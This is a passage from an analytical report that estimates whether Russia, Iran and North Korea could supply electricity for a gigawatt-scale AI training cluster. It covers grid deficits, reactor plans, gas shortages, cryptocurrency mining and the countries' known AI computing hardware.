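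The Energy Ministry wants to discourage companies from reserving power they don't use. It proposes that, from 2027, large data centers pay for transmission on at least 70% of the capacity they request, with a transition period for those above 5 MW. Ofgem's security deposits in Britain address the same problem. The charge would add little to the costs of a frontier cluster that runs at 60–80% of capacity.

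### Three official numbers

Reports on Russian data centers repeat three figures, and each of them means something different from what it appears to.

www1.ru's *Mining, AI, and Data Centers Begin to Compete for Electricity in Russia* puts the load from data centers and crypto mining at 4 GW, or about 2% of national consumption. A constant 4 GW would be 3%. The number seems to come from the System Operator, whose total of 4,325 MW is the maximum that the sites may draw. Opadchiy estimates their actual consumption at 29.5 TWh a year, or 26.2 TWh after the ban on mining in parts of the country. That is an average of 3.0 to 3.4 GW. The permitted maximum has more than doubled since July 2023, when it was 1,762 MW.

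The second figure is the 2 to 2.5 GW that AI data centers will supposedly need by 2030. www1.ru's *Ministry of Energy Estimates Energy Needs for AI Data Centers* reports that Deputy Energy Minister Petr Konyushenko gave this figure after a meeting with the industry and attributed it to the companies. ServerNews' *В Москве закончилась электроэнергия для новых дата-центров* reports a government forecast of 2.5 GW in 2030 for all data centers, not only those for AI. In September 2026 the Energy Ministry forecast 15.3 GW within five years. The last number presumably includes mining and measures permitted capacity, but the range still shows how uncertain future demand is. One reference load would take about half of the 2 to 2.5 GW, which is best treated as what the companies would like to have.

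Aris's *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* (2026) gives the third figure, the 1.5 to 2 GW that Russia reportedly freed in Siberia and the Far East by cracking down on illegal mining, but names no source. In September 2026, Khlebov reported a much smaller change. Data centers and legal mines in Siberia had used 3.6 TWh less over the previous 12 months, an average of 0.4 GW. He linked the drop to the mining ban that took effect in the southeast in January 2025 (RusCable's *Системный оператор определил приоритеты подготовки энергосистемы Сибири*, 2026). Opadchiy's estimate of the ban's effect is almost the same, at 3.4 TWh.

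Illegal miners hide their consumption, so the larger figure could still be correct. But the measured saving would supply only a third of the reference load, and it is in the part of Siberia that was already short of power, so most of it has probably gone to reducing that shortage.

### Putin's reactors

At an AI conference in Moscow in November 2025, Putin said that data centers' power use would more than triple this decade and that Russia would keep building them at nuclear plants. He also promised 38 new reactors in less than two decades, mainly in the Urals, Siberia and the Far East, according to Xinhua's *Power use of data centers in Russia to more than triple*. He proposed small reactors, on land or on barges, for places where users need fast answers, and said Russia would produce them in series (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear energy can power Russia's AI, says Putin*).

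Russia is among the world's most experienced reactor builders, so its plan to finish 38 reactors in two decades is plausible. The country had 34 working reactors on October 1, 2026, and seven under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Russia* (2026). Work on those seven began between April 2019 and January 2026, or about one a year. The plan requires finishing about two a year. The association considers the target feasible but says construction has to speed up significantly.

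Russia is also closing old reactors. The System Operator's draft plan for 2027 to 2032 adds 5,000 MW of nuclear capacity and retires 4,417 MW, as RusCable's *Системный оператор разработал проект СиПР ЭЭС России на 2027–2032 годы* (2026) reports. The net gain over six years is 583 MW, half the reference load. Even that gain requires every large reactor now under construction to start by the end of 2032, including Kursk II-3, where work began only in January 2026. Construction of the neighboring Kursk II-2 has already taken seven and a half years.

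At that pace, a large reactor begun in 2027 would start in the second half of 2034 or later. The current projects are also not where Putin wants the new ones. Of the 5.3 GW under construction, only an experimental 300 MW reactor near Tomsk and two small floating reactors for a mine on the Arctic coast are east of the Urals. Construction of the first floating unit began in August 2022. Its reactors should produce somewhat more than 50 MW each, so the reference load would need more than 20 such reactors. A small reactor might power a modest data center in the early 2030s, but a gigawatt of such capacity is unlikely before the 2040s.

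Putting data centers beside existing reactors is much quicker, and the state nuclear company Rosatom already has one near its Kalinin plant, northwest of Moscow. This reduces the need for new transmission lines but adds no generating capacity. Kalinin belongs to the Center grid, where a cluster of data centers would compete with Moscow for power. The Leningrad plant is in the Northwest, which has surplus power, but the licenses of two of its older reactors expire in 2030 and their replacements may not be ready by then.

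### The clusters Russia is known to have

Russian companies have published little about their AI hardware since the sanctions of 2022. The largest machine they have described in detail is probably Chervonenkis, which the technology company Yandex built in 2021 with about 1,600 of Nvidia's A100 chips. It has about 500 H100e, and its servers need a little over 1 MW. HSE University in Moscow says it plans to open a cluster by the end of 2026 with a peak of 360 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic. If the chips run half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, as is usual, the cluster will have about 90 H100e.

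Both machines are tiny compared with the 1.27 million H100e that the reference load could support. Russia may well have larger unannounced clusters, particularly for the military or for the state bank Sber, which trains its own models. But the data centers that could hold them are not very large either.

Cloud.ru, a former Sber subsidiary, leases 56.1 MW in total (www1.ru, *30 Billion for Clouds*, 2026). Yandex planned to open a site of more than 40 MW in the Vladimir region, east of Moscow, in 2026 (Yandex Cloud, *Infrastructure updates*). These buildings mostly serve ordinary cloud customers. If Cloud.ru replaced everything in its leased space with Huawei chips as inefficient as those at Horinger, it would have about 22,000 H100e, assuming a PUE of 1.2.

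Russia's commercial data centers had about 85,800 rack spaces in total at the end of 2025. Older halls were designed for 5 to 8 kW per rack. At that density, all the spaces together would support 430 to 690 MW, less than the IT power of one reference load. Cloud.ru says that a modern rack of AI servers uses around 150 kW, so operators could not simply install them in place of existing servers, and Russia would have to build a frontier cluster from scratch.

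Cloud.ru wants to do this on a small scale. It plans to spend about 30 billion rubles ($365 million at the late November exchange rate) on its own site near Moscow and is testing Russian and Chinese servers for it. As of April 2026, it had not set a construction schedule.

### Cold air and Chinese customers

If Russia can't fill large data centers itself, it could rent them to China. Aris writes that China "has already signed up to be a customer" for Siberian computing, but he names no contract and later says only that Alibaba and Tencent are reportedly exploring Russian cloud infrastructure. www1.ru's *Russia can earn billions from data center services exports* (2026) explains what the two companies could save but likewise mentions no agreement.

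Opadchiy's data suggest that the trade had barely begun in early 2026. The East, which includes the Khabarovsk and Primorye regions on the Chinese border, had 7 MW of data centers and mines, and no new ones with approved connection terms. Siberia had far more capacity, but largely for mining. The demand that Aris documents best comes from Chinese carmakers such as Chery and Geely, whose spending on Russian cloud services has risen thirteenfold. They need Russian servers because Russian law requires companies to keep Russian customers' personal data in the country, but they do not need a frontier cluster.

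Cheap power is the main selling point. Developers in the Far East's special zones pay 4.5 to 6.5 rubles per kilowatt-hour. Aris gives the price as 4.5 to 6.5 US cents, which would be right at 100 rubles to the dollar, but at the late November rate of about 82 it is 5.5 to 7.9 cents. He also estimates that a 10 MW site costs $475,000 a month to run in Siberia, compared with over $1.1 million in Shanghai. The saving of about $7.5 million a year is a little over 2% of the roughly $320 million it costs to build and equip a 10 MW AI data center, assuming a PUE of 1.2 and Epoch AI's capital costs.

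A Chinese company that wants cheap electricity and cold winters can also find both in Inner Mongolia, where Horinger is. There it would deal with Chinese courts and a Chinese grid, and it wouldn't risk American sanctions for sending Nvidia chips to Russia. Siberia's electricity prices should therefore be compared with Inner Mongolia's rather than Shanghai's, though Siberia might still attract a company that can't get a grid connection in China.

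The climate in the Khabarovsk region does help, since outside air can cool servers for eight to nine months a year. If this lowered the average PUE from 1.2 to 1.1, the reference load would use almost 0.9 TWh less electricity, saving about $50 to $70 million at local prices. The operator would still have to buy chillers for the summer.

Cold weather also makes peak demand easier to meet. National demand peaks in January, when data centers need the least cooling and gas turbines produce more than they do in summer. Abu Dhabi's demand peaks in the summer heat, which increases cooling needs and reduces turbine output.

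### Russian turbines and Ukrainian drones

Officials have suggested that data centers in crowded regions should provide their own power plants. About 13% of the people in High Energy's survey said they were building generation, and 38% said they were considering it. Most projects use gas engines, which are cheaper and easier to find than turbines. But each engine produces only 2 to 4 MW, so a site drawing 1.2 GW would need 300 to 600 of them, not counting spares.

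Siemens supplied many of Russia's large gas turbines until it left after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Power Machines, a Russian manufacturer, now makes a turbine of about 170 MW derived from a Siemens design, and the state-owned United Engine Corporation makes one of about 110 MW. Seven of the larger turbines or eleven of the smaller ones could supply the reference load. Russia therefore has a domestic option that most countries under sanctions lack, but both models are fairly new in service and neither company makes many.

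The draft grid plan calls for 7.4 GW of new gas-fired capacity to open between 2027 and 2032, or about 1.2 GW a year. A dedicated plant for one cluster would need as many turbines as a full year of those additions. The government could divert turbines from other projects, but that would leave less power for the cities and factories those projects were meant to supply.

The war adds a risk that American developers don't face. Reports of power outages in Russia rose by about a third in 2025 as Ukraine attacked more infrastructure, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia sees power outages rise by third* (2025). The newspaper used an AI model to find posts about electrical incidents on 214 regional Telegram channels. Where the posts gave a cause, it was most often extreme heat, so the increase doesn't directly measure damage from strikes. The southern region of Krasnodar had the most outages.

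A cluster and the substation beside it would still be attractive targets. Ukrainian drones have hit oil facilities around St. Petersburg and along the Volga, the two areas where Opadchiy sees spare power. The Kursk reactors are only about 60 km from Ukraine. Siberia is much safer, which may be a better argument for building there than its electricity balance.

### Would power stop Russia if it had the chips?

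Kirill Chernovol, a researcher at the Gaidar Institute in Moscow, says in the institute's *Kirill Chernovol* (2026) that Russia's gas and coal make a fuel shortage unlikely, but he expects local power shortages unless the country builds infrastructure in time. His assessment partly supports the optimistic view that Russia has the power and lacks only the chips.

The optimists are probably right that Russia could power a single cluster. It could obtain much of the power by shutting down legal crypto mines, as it has already done in southeastern Siberia. The consultancy NF Group puts the capacity of commercial, state and corporate data centers at about 1.8 GW. If the rest of the System Operator's 4.3 GW is mining, the mines have permission to draw about 2.5 GW, twice the reference load. The mines are scattered, so the government would have to spread a training run over many sites or build lines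 to a central site.

Small sites are also quicker to connect. The Energy Ministry says data centers of 30 MW can join the grid promptly, while those of 200 to 300 MW need more extensive construction. The Stolypin Institute, a Russian economic research group, has proposed several linked sites of up to 200 MW each in eastern Siberia. Six sites at the full 200 MW would match the reference load. Russia might find 1.2 GW within two or three years by closing cryptocurrency mines and using some of the Northwest's surplus power, but it has no comparable way to obtain 1.27 million H100e.

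Money would be a serious problem for a private developer. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power is 3.1 trillion rubles at the late November exchange rate, a hundred times Cloud.ru's planned investment. Borrowing that much at 15% would cost about 470 billion rubles a year in interest. But 3.1 trillion rubles is about a quarter of Russia's annual defense budget, so the government could pay it if it considered the cluster important enough.

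The pessimistic view is more convincing if Russia uses Huawei's chips. The less efficient variant of the reference load would draw 3.2 GW and use 28 TWh a year, about as much as all of Russia's data centers and crypto mines use now. Closing the mines would no longer free enough power, so Russia would also need new power plants. The surplus regions would probably struggle to absorb the load.

The same applies to a second or third cluster with better chips. Under the draft plan, Russia will add about 15 GW of capacity, net of retirements, by 2032, including 4.8 GW of wind and solar. The System Operator expects peak demand on the main grid to rise by about 15 GW from the January 2026 record. That forecast includes some data center growth, but several frontier clusters would add much more demand than it assumes.

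The plants and lines in the plan may also open late. Denis Pilenieks, the System Operator's development director, said in October 2026 that limited funds force companies to choose among the plan's projects, according to RusCable's *Системный оператор провел расширенное экспертное обсуждение основных параметров проекта СиПР ЭЭС* (2026). A state cluster could get priority, but a program on the scale of the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would need its own power plants, which Russia would probably not finish before the mid-2030s.

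## Iran: a gas giant with a power deficit

Iran has the world's second-largest proven reserves of natural gas and generates about 86% of its electricity from gas, yet it rations power in summer and winter. *Iran's energy growth slows to a crawl as demand races ahead* (Khatinoglu, 2026) puts the country's 2025 generation at almost 399 TWh, over a third more than Britain's. That year Iran became a net importer of electricity for the first time. A decade earlier, its net exports were about 8 TWh a year.

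### From 98.8 GW to 68.4 GW

Iran's power plants have a nameplate capacity of 98.8 GW. According to Iran International's *War damage adds new strain to Iran’s blackout-prone power grid* (2026), the research center of Iran's parliament expected them to deliver at most 68.4 GW at any one time in the summer of 2026, against peak demand of more than 81 GW. The center forecast a peak deficit of 13.6 GW. At full nameplate capacity, the plants would have exceeded peak demand by about 17 GW.

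War damage explains part of the missing 30 GW. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and the strikes knocked out about 4.2 GW of generating capacity and damaged more than 2,000 sites on the grid. Calcalist's *Heat, war and Trump's threats push Iran toward an electricity crisis* attributes these figures to Mohammad Allahdad, who runs the state power company Tavanir. Calcalist adds the 4.2 GW to the forecast deficit, but the parliamentary report came out in June, so it probably already includes the damage.

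Drought has cut hydropower from about 34 TWh in 2019 to 12 TWh in 2025. The lost output averages 2.5 GW, twice what the reference load needs. The effect on the peak hour could be larger, because operators normally save water for that hour. Iran's dams have about 12 GW of turbines. If low reservoirs kept half of that capacity offline, the drought would account for 6 GW of the gap.

Heat removes a similar amount of capacity. In mid-July 2026, temperatures averaged about 41°C. At that temperature, a gas turbine loses 13–23% of its rated output, by the rule of thumb used for Abu Dhabi. Steam plants lose less, so the loss across all of Iran's fuel-burning plants might be a tenth of their capacity, or 8 GW. That leaves about 12 GW to be explained by breakdowns, overhauls, fuel shortages and the loss of solar output after sunset. This division is rough, but it suggests that repairing the war damage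 would close only a small part of the gap.

Many of Iran's power plants are old. Umud Shokri, an energy strategist writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, puts the average efficiency of the country's thermal plants below 40%. The grid loses up to 13% of the electricity it carries. Shokri also notes that demand has grown twice as fast as generation since 2018.

Low prices encourage that growth and leave little money for new plants. CoinGeek's *Illegal crypto mining threatens Iran's power grid* puts the electricity cost of mining one bitcoin in Iran at $1,324 and the electricity required at up to 155,000 kilowatt-hours. These figures imply a price of about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the reference load would cost about $90 million a year to run, versus about $1 billion at $100 per megawatt-hour. A state cluster would gain nothing from the discount, since the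 government pays for the subsidy.

Iran's generating capacity grows by about 2.2% a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran adds 668 MW of generating capacity in a week* (2026). The national development plan sets a target of 124.5 GW by 2028, as summarized in the IEA's *Seventh Development Plan Bill (1402–1406)*. Iran would need another 26 GW to reach that target, which would take more than ten years at the present growth rate.

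Sanctions have also held back the gas supply. South Pars, the offshore field that Iran shares with Qatar, holds over 40% of Iran's gas reserves. As a field empties, its pressure drops, and operators need large compressors to keep the gas flowing. After the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran signed a $5 billion contract with a group led by the French company Total, half of it for a 20,000-ton platform with two such compressors. Total left after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018, and its Chinese partner, CNPC, soon followed, Iran International reports. Only a few Western companies can build these platforms. Iran uses smaller ones of 4,000 to 5,000 tons, which experts cited by Iran International do not expect to stop the decline.

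### A surplus in April, blackouts in July

On April 8, 2026, after more than five weeks of bombing, Energy Minister Abbas Aliabadi announced that Iran had surplus generating capacity. He added that this depended largely on how much electricity people used (Baghishov, 2026, *Iran's energy minister reveals surplus capacity in national power grid*).

His claim is compatible with the parliamentary forecast. Iran's electricity output averaged about 46 GW in 2025, and April demand is usually modest because few people need heating or air conditioning. Strikes on steel and petrochemical plants had lowered demand further. Even the 68.4 GW expected for the summer would have left a comfortable surplus in April, so Iran could have run the reference load that month without cutting anyone off.

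By July 7, demand had reached 70.4 GW after rising 3.5 GW in one day. It passed 75.5 GW the following week. Tehran began scheduled blackouts, and many factories had to stop two days a week. Officials warned of further outages at night.

The summer seems to have gone somewhat better than forecast. At a press conference in September, Allahdad put the largest shortfall at about 10 GW, compared with 20 GW in 2025, Mehr News Agency reported. Tavanir disconnected customers about 389,000 times, down from 850,000 the year before. Aliabadi had credited the improvement to 9 GW of capacity added or returned to service since the previous summer's peak, according to the news agency ILNA.

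Allahdad's comparison may overstate his company's progress. The parliamentary researchers expected the 2026 deficit to be about 1.1 GW smaller than the previous year's, which implies a deficit of 14.7 GW in 2025. From that starting point, the shortfall fell by about a third rather than half. The bombed factories also used less electricity, which reduced the shortfall without any improvement by the power company.

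On July 21, Iranians cut their electricity consumption by a record 1,520 MW in a national campaign. Mehr reported that Allahdad compared this with three large power plants, or the peak demand of two medium-sized provinces such as Semnan and North Khorasan. The reference load would have used almost four-fifths of that saving.

### The winter fuel shortage

Iran runs short of gas in winter. Household use often exceeds 700 million cubic metres a day in cold weather, according to the Financial Tribune, an Iranian business newspaper. Iran normally sells a total of about 650 million cubic metres of processed gas a day, according to MEES. When homes need more, the government has to take gas from factories and power plants.

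In December 2024, Iran was short of about 350 million cubic metres of gas a day and had to choose between supplying homes and supplying power plants. Cutting off homes would have been dangerous and left most families without heat, so the government cut supplies to power plants. Within days, 17 plants had shut down completely and the rest were only partly running, according to Fassihi and Nikounazar in *Iran's regime in 'dire straits' as it faces energy crisis*.

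The shortage in the winter of 2026–27 will probably be worse. In March, strikes hit the onshore plants that process gas from South Pars. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on November 21 that the attacks had knocked out 240 million cubic metres a day and that Iran had restored only about 100 million, according to Eurasia Review's *Iran Braces For Winter Gas Shortages As War Damage Deepens Energy Crisis*. Adding the remaining 140 million to the 250 to 300 million he gave for the usual winter deficit makes a shortage of 390 to 440 million cubic metres a day. Other officials' estimates range from 400 to 530 million.

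The oil minister had been much more hopeful in August. He put the lost output at 95 million cubic metres and promised to restore it by the end of September, according to The National's *Iran loses 95 million cubic metres of natural gas output* (2026). He may have counted only the loss that remained after workers sent gas to undamaged plants. Even so, the repairs are late. *Iran heads into winter without enough gas to heat homes* (Azarmehr, 2026) reports that the date for one damaged South Pars unit has slipped from December to February 2027 and another unit has been offline since the war of June 2025. Azarmehr is a harsh critic of the Iranian government, but these delays fit the president's own figures.

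Tavanir began rolling blackouts on November 22, and Allahdad blamed a fuel shortage at power plants. The company planned to cut power nationwide for two hours every other day from December 1, and daily if the weather got colder, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran grapples with deepening energy crisis amid war deadlock*.

Power plants can also burn diesel or mazut, a heavy fuel oil, but this makes the air much dirtier. An oil-fired plant for the reference load would use about 45,000 barrels a day, as it would in Saudi Arabia. An American naval blockade has made it harder for Iran to export oil since April, so the government could probably spare that much if it had a suitable plant to burn it.

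### How much one cluster would add

The reference load is small compared with Iran's annual output but large compared with its peak deficit. The table shows both comparisons and includes the less efficient variant, which uses chips like those at Horinger. The gas figures assume a plant efficiency of 40%.

| | Reference load | Less efficient variant |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power (GW) | 1.2 | 3.2 |
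| Energy per year at full use (TWh) | 10.5 | 27.9 |
| Share of electricity generated in 2025 | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Peak deficit, up from the forecast 13.6 GW | 14.8 GW | 16.8 GW |
| Increase in the forecast deficit | 9% | 23% |
| Increase in the reported deficit of about 10 GW | 12% | 32% |
| Gas needed (million cubic metres a day) | 7 | 18 |

The reference load would use a smaller share of annual electricity in Iran than in Britain (3.6%) or the UAE (6.1%). But Britain and the UAE probably have at least 1.2 GW to spare at peak demand, while in Iran every megawatt for the cluster would have to come from customers who are already short of power. Based on Tavanir's estimate of average household use, the reference load would consume as much electricity as 3.3 million homes.

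Iran could import only part of the power it lacks. Shokri estimates that Turkey and Azerbaijan could together supply 850 MW. For the summer of 2026, Iran arranged to import 300 MW from its northern neighbors, according to Iran Daily's *Iran to import 300 MW from northern neighbors for summer peak*. A planned link with Russia might eventually carry up to 1 GW.

Gas for one cluster would be easier to find. The cluster would need seven million cubic metres a day, which would add less than 2% to the winter shortage. Iran exported six times that much in 2025. The International Energy Agency and the World Bank estimate that it also loses 88 million cubic metres a day to leaks, flaring (burning off unwanted gas) and inefficiency. Capturing a twelfth of those losses would be enough, although the waste gas comes from many places and needs cleaning before a turbine can burn it.

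Iran can also generate more power from the gas it already burns. In July 2026 it added a steam unit of about 160 MW to gas turbines at Asaluyeh, on the Gulf coast, converting them to combined-cycle operation for $142 million. Eight such units could supply the reference load without extra fuel and would cost a little over $1.1 billion. They would need gas turbines that do not yet have a steam unit, and enough gas to keep those turbines running.

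But Iran needs new plants just to keep up with its other customers. The Energy Ministry expected demand to grow by more than 5% in 2026. Growth of 5% on the 2025 peak of about 79 GW would add about 4 GW, or more than three reference loads.

Cooling would also compete with households for water. In some drought-stricken areas, Iranians have cut their daily water use to less than 150 litres per person. Cooling the site entirely by evaporation would take as much water as almost 300,000 people use at that rate. A site on the Gulf could use seawater, but it would be in the humid south, where the war damaged the grid.

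### Can the government favor one user?

National averages and deficits matter less if the government can supply the cluster and let others go without. The government already prioritizes some customers over others. In winter, homes get gas before power plants do. In May 2025, the Interior Ministry ordered heavy industry to cut its electricity use by 90%, according to Shokri. In July 2026, officials asked the rest of the country to save power so that the hot southern provinces could have uninterrupted supply.

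A government with this much control could allocate 1.2 GW to a cluster, but doing so would reduce production elsewhere and anger the public. Nasrallah Pejmanfar, a member of parliament, says 600,000 people lost their jobs in six months because of electricity shortages. He did not explain how he got that number, but large job losses are plausible when factories close one or two days a week. Steel and petrochemical plants also earn foreign currency, which Iran would need to buy chips.

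Cryptocurrency mining offers a partial test, because it uses about as much power as a frontier cluster. A mining machine repeats a simple calculation, and its owner earns coins when the machine finds a valid answer. According to ILNA, Tavanir estimates that Iran has more than 500,000 illegal machines, each using about 2,650 kilowatt-hours a month. That is 3.6 kW per machine and 1.8 GW in total, one and a half times the reference load.

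Sözcü's *Santraller vurulunca İran 50 milyar TL kar eden gizli para makinesinin tuşuna* gives a different estimate of 700,000 machines drawing about 1 GW, or 1.4 kW each, which is low for modern equipment. The Turkish newspaper also says Tavanir blames mining for 20% of the power deficit. That would be 2 GW of the 10 GW shortfall in 2026, close to the total from Tavanir's machine count.

Cryptocurrency mining makes the blackouts worse but cannot be their main cause, since the 1 GW it uses is less than a tenth of the deficit forecast for the summer. Mild spring weather and idle factories explain the return of electricity during the war better than the shutdown of the mines, which Sözcü gives as the main reason.

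The government legalized licensed mining in 2019, and Jakub Zurawinski, who runs the crypto payment company Ari10, describes the industry as a state-backed way to turn subsidized electricity into assets that Iran can trade abroad. The US government has accused Nobitex, Iran's largest crypto exchange, of handling hundreds of millions of dollars for the central bank and the Revolutionary Guards. Officials might therefore want to protect mining, but this is weak evidence that miners get their power because the state protects them.

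Tavanir cuts off licensed cryptocurrency mines from late May to late September, when power is scarcest. Hadi Sefidmou, who oversees mining at Tavanir, did not give a total for the licensed mines' consumption. Illegal miners keep running because they tap power lines directly or connect ahead of the meter. It is easy to steal a few megawatts this way in Iran, but that is of little use to a site that needs 1.2 GW.

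Tavanir looks for them with smart meters, data on flows through the local network, and help from the security services. But tips from the public have led to more than 70% of the machines it has collected, according to Allahdad. An informant gets 3 million tomans (about $16 at the July 2026 exchange rate) for each of the first ten machines and less for each one after that.

Enforcement has been patchy. In September 2026, inspectors found about 3,000 mining machines using more than 70% of the electricity at an industrial estate in Behbahan, in the southwest. It was the third such discovery there. The owners may have had protection from local officials or found the penalties affordable. On December 2, members of parliament backed amendments that declare unlicensed mining illegal, according to PRIME.

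### Why a cluster is harder to supply than a mine

The Behbahan machines would have drawn about 11 MW, less than 1% of the reference load. Illegal miners can spread across thousands of homes, farms and workshops and use spare capacity on local lines, but a 1.2 GW cluster needs its own high-voltage connection. The government could divide the cluster among several sites, but they would need fast links between them, while a mine needs very little bandwidth.

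Mining machines also work independently. If the power fails, they lose a few seconds of work and resume when it returns. The chips in a training run depend on each other's results, so when some lose power, the whole run usually has to restart from its last saved copy, losing the work done since.

A training cluster could still keep operating despite short, predictable cuts. Two hours every other day is 4% of the time, within the 5% that Epoch AI considers workable. With enough warning, the operator could save the model and shut down cleanly. Unannounced cuts, which Iranian media reported around Tehran in July, would be much more disruptive.

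Following the licensed miners' schedule would be ruinous for an AI data center. The miners shut down from late May to late September, about 124 days, or a third of the year. If $26 billion of servers and networks were written off over five years, leaving them idle that long would waste about $1.8 billion of their value each summer. Miners can make up for the downtime because their machines are cheaper and their electricity is very cheap the rest of the year.

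A site in Iran would therefore need either guaranteed priority on the grid all year or its own power plant, perhaps with Iranian-made turbines. One of the biggest illegal cryptocurrency mines discovered in 2026, at Eshtehard near Tehran, ran on gas instead of grid electricity, but it had only 362 machines, which would draw about 1.3 MW. A plant for the cluster would have to generate almost a thousand times as much power, and the government would have to keep supplying it with gas in winter while shutting down power plants that serve the public.

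### The computers Iran has

Iran has never shown that it can give AI computers this kind of priority. Sharif University of Technology in Tehran hosted the data center behind the country's national AI platform, yet power cuts in summer 2026 took the university's servers offline during final exams. Administrators postponed 38 tests, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Iranians suffer from power blackouts during war and heatwave*.

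Iran's best-known AI supercomputer is Simorgh, launched in 2021 with a capacity of 0.56 petaflops, according to Diario Las Américas' *La IA iraní bajo las bombas*. If that figure refers to the 64-bit arithmetic normally used to rate supercomputers, Simorgh is about as fast as eight Nvidia H100 chips. Iranian buyers have paid up to three times the world price for AI chips on the gray market.

The government has announced more than it is known to have built. Mehr News Agency's *ایران 2025 تک مصنوعی ذہانت کے تین ہائی ٹیک جی پی یو* reported a plan to open three AI computing centers by July 2025, in Tehran, on Kish Island and elsewhere, but did not give their power or number of chips. In March 2025, the government unveiled its national AI platform, which more than 100 professors and researchers had worked on.

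In April 2026, an air strike hit the Sharif data center (News, *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital*, 2026). The vice-presidency for science says the core of the national AI platform and its software survived (Tehran Times, *National AI platform to be redeveloped*). It wants private companies to help replace the lost computing capacity, which suggests that the state had little hardware in reserve.

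A larger data center may exist under an office building in Pardis, near Tehran. It has 400 server racks and Huawei equipment smuggled into the country in 24 containers, according to CircleID's *Iran Nears Completion of Internet Kill Switch Amid Protests, Says Iran International*. It is meant to run banking, payments and other services when Iran disconnects from the global internet. At 10 kW per rack, typical of ordinary servers, it would have 4 MW of IT power, or 0.4% of the reference load.

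According to Vestnik Kavkaza, First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref still wants Iran to rank among the world's top ten countries in AI before the current government's term ends, and a meeting he chaired approved a roadmap. Some Iranians see electricity as the main obstacle. In *Iran's energy shortages 'threat' to national security, technology development* (2024), the strategic analyst Navid Kamali called the power deficit a fundamental threat to the country's technological development.

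Kamali is right about a gigawatt-scale program, but Iran could power a much larger AI cluster than any it is known to have. In the summer of 2026, a Tavanir campaign removed 118 MW of illegal load of all kinds from the grid. At a PUE of 1.2, that much power would run about 47,000 H100e of Huawei chips, assuming they were as inefficient as those at Horinger. Iran would have great difficulty buying that many chips, and at this scale chips would limit it more than power would. It would lack both the chips and the power for the full reference load.

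## North Korea: a cluster that would take a large share of national output

The reference load would use 2.6% of Iran's annual electricity output, but about 42% of North Korea's. South Korea's statistics agency, Statistics Korea, estimates that the North generated 25.3 TWh in 2024, 4.2% as much as the South, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea drums up renewable energy use amid sanctions-caused electricity shortage* (2026). That is an average of 2.9 GW, of which the reference load would need 1.2 GW.

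Statistics Korea estimated that North Korea's power plants had 8.22 GW of nameplate capacity in 2021, according to Joo Sung-ha's *무기는 만드는데 ‘발전’은 못 해* (2026). American government data, compiled in TheGlobalEconomy.com's *North Korea*, imply about 8.4 GW in 2023. Average output is about a third of that, because the plants lack water, coal and spare parts.

### How good are the estimates?

North Korea publishes no figures for its generating capacity, and Jones points out in *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* that the country has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s. South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, estimates the size of North Korea's economy from its own intelligence and trade data, according to CNA's *North Korea growth topped 3% for third straight year in 2025* (2026).

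Independent estimates of North Korea's electricity output differ widely. 38 North's *North Korea's Energy Sector* (2023) compares two for 2020. Statistics Korea put the total at 23.9 TWh, while the Nautilus Institute, an American research group, put it at 14 TWh. They roughly agree on hydropower (12.8 and 10.7 TWh), so most of the gap comes from coal and other thermal plants (11.2 and 3.3 TWh). Neither organization explains its method in enough detail to show which estimate is right.

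A North Korean power official said in 2021 that 70% of the country's energy came from renewables. That figure is about equally close to hydropower's share in the Nautilus estimate for 2020 (76%) and in Statistics Korea's for 2021 (63%), though 38 North thinks it fits the Nautilus estimate better.

Joo, a journalist who lived in Pyongyang in the 1990s, suspects that the South Korean figures are too high because the North inflates its statistics. In 1997, a senior railway official told him that the country was producing only 1.6 GW. Based on defectors' accounts, Joo thinks supply has roughly doubled since then, which would bring it close to Statistics Korea's average of 2.9 GW. This evidence is thin, but it supports the higher estimate. Output probably did not grow in 2025, because the Bank of Korea estimates that electricity, gas and water production fell by 0.4% as thermal generation declined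 (Herald Business, *North Korea's economy grows at 3%-plus rate for 3rd straight year*, 2026).

### From 50 MW to a gigawatt

The table compares clusters of four sizes with both estimates, assuming a PUE of 1.2 and full use.

| | 50 MW cluster | 200 MW cluster | Reference load | Less efficient variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power (GW) | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Energy per year (TWh) | 0.5 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 27.9 |
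| Share of 25.3 TWh (Statistics Korea, 2024) | 2% | 8% | 42% | 110% |
| The same, with 30% lost on the way to the site | 3% | 12% | 59% | 158% |
| Share of 14 TWh (Nautilus, 2020) | 4% | 15% | 75% | 199% |

The less efficient variant would use more electricity than the whole country generates, even on the higher estimate. Line losses (fourth row) matter for any site far from a power plant. VOA Korea's *북한 중소형 수력발전소 추진* puts them at about 30%, and Joo gives a range of 20% to more than 50%.

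A 50 MW cluster would be manageable for North Korea. The 413 gigawatt-hours of electricity it sold to China in 2021, for $16.9 million, would cover almost four-fifths of the cluster's annual needs. The cluster could provide computing power equivalent to about 63,000 H100s with the chips planned for Stargate UAE, or 24,000 with Huawei chips like those at Horinger.

A 200 MW cluster would take a twelfth of national output, or an eighth with typical line losses. The government could find that much for a project it valued highly, but it would be taking power from factories and cities that already have too little. Electricity therefore probably becomes a serious limit between 100 and 200 MW, or at about half that size if Nautilus is right.

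### Dams, coal and solar panels

About 60% of North Korea's generating capacity is hydropower and 40% is coal, according to 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang*. Hydropower output drops sharply in winter, when rivers freeze, and again in the spring drought. In 2021, dams produced an average of 1.8 GW and thermal plants 1.1 GW. If hydropower output fell to half its average in January, the country would have 2 GW in total, and the reference load would take 60% of it. That load, about 1.2 GW, is more than the average output of all the thermal plants combined.

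The thermal plants are also old. The largest, at Pukchang, dates from 1972. North Korea has built no new coal plants in the past decade and has trouble even replacing equipment. In early 2017, it smuggled in two second-hand 200 MW turbines by sea for Pukchang and a plant in Pyongyang, and one of the turbines broke down within a year, Joo writes. Six working turbines of that size would supply the reference load, if the country could get enough coal to run them.

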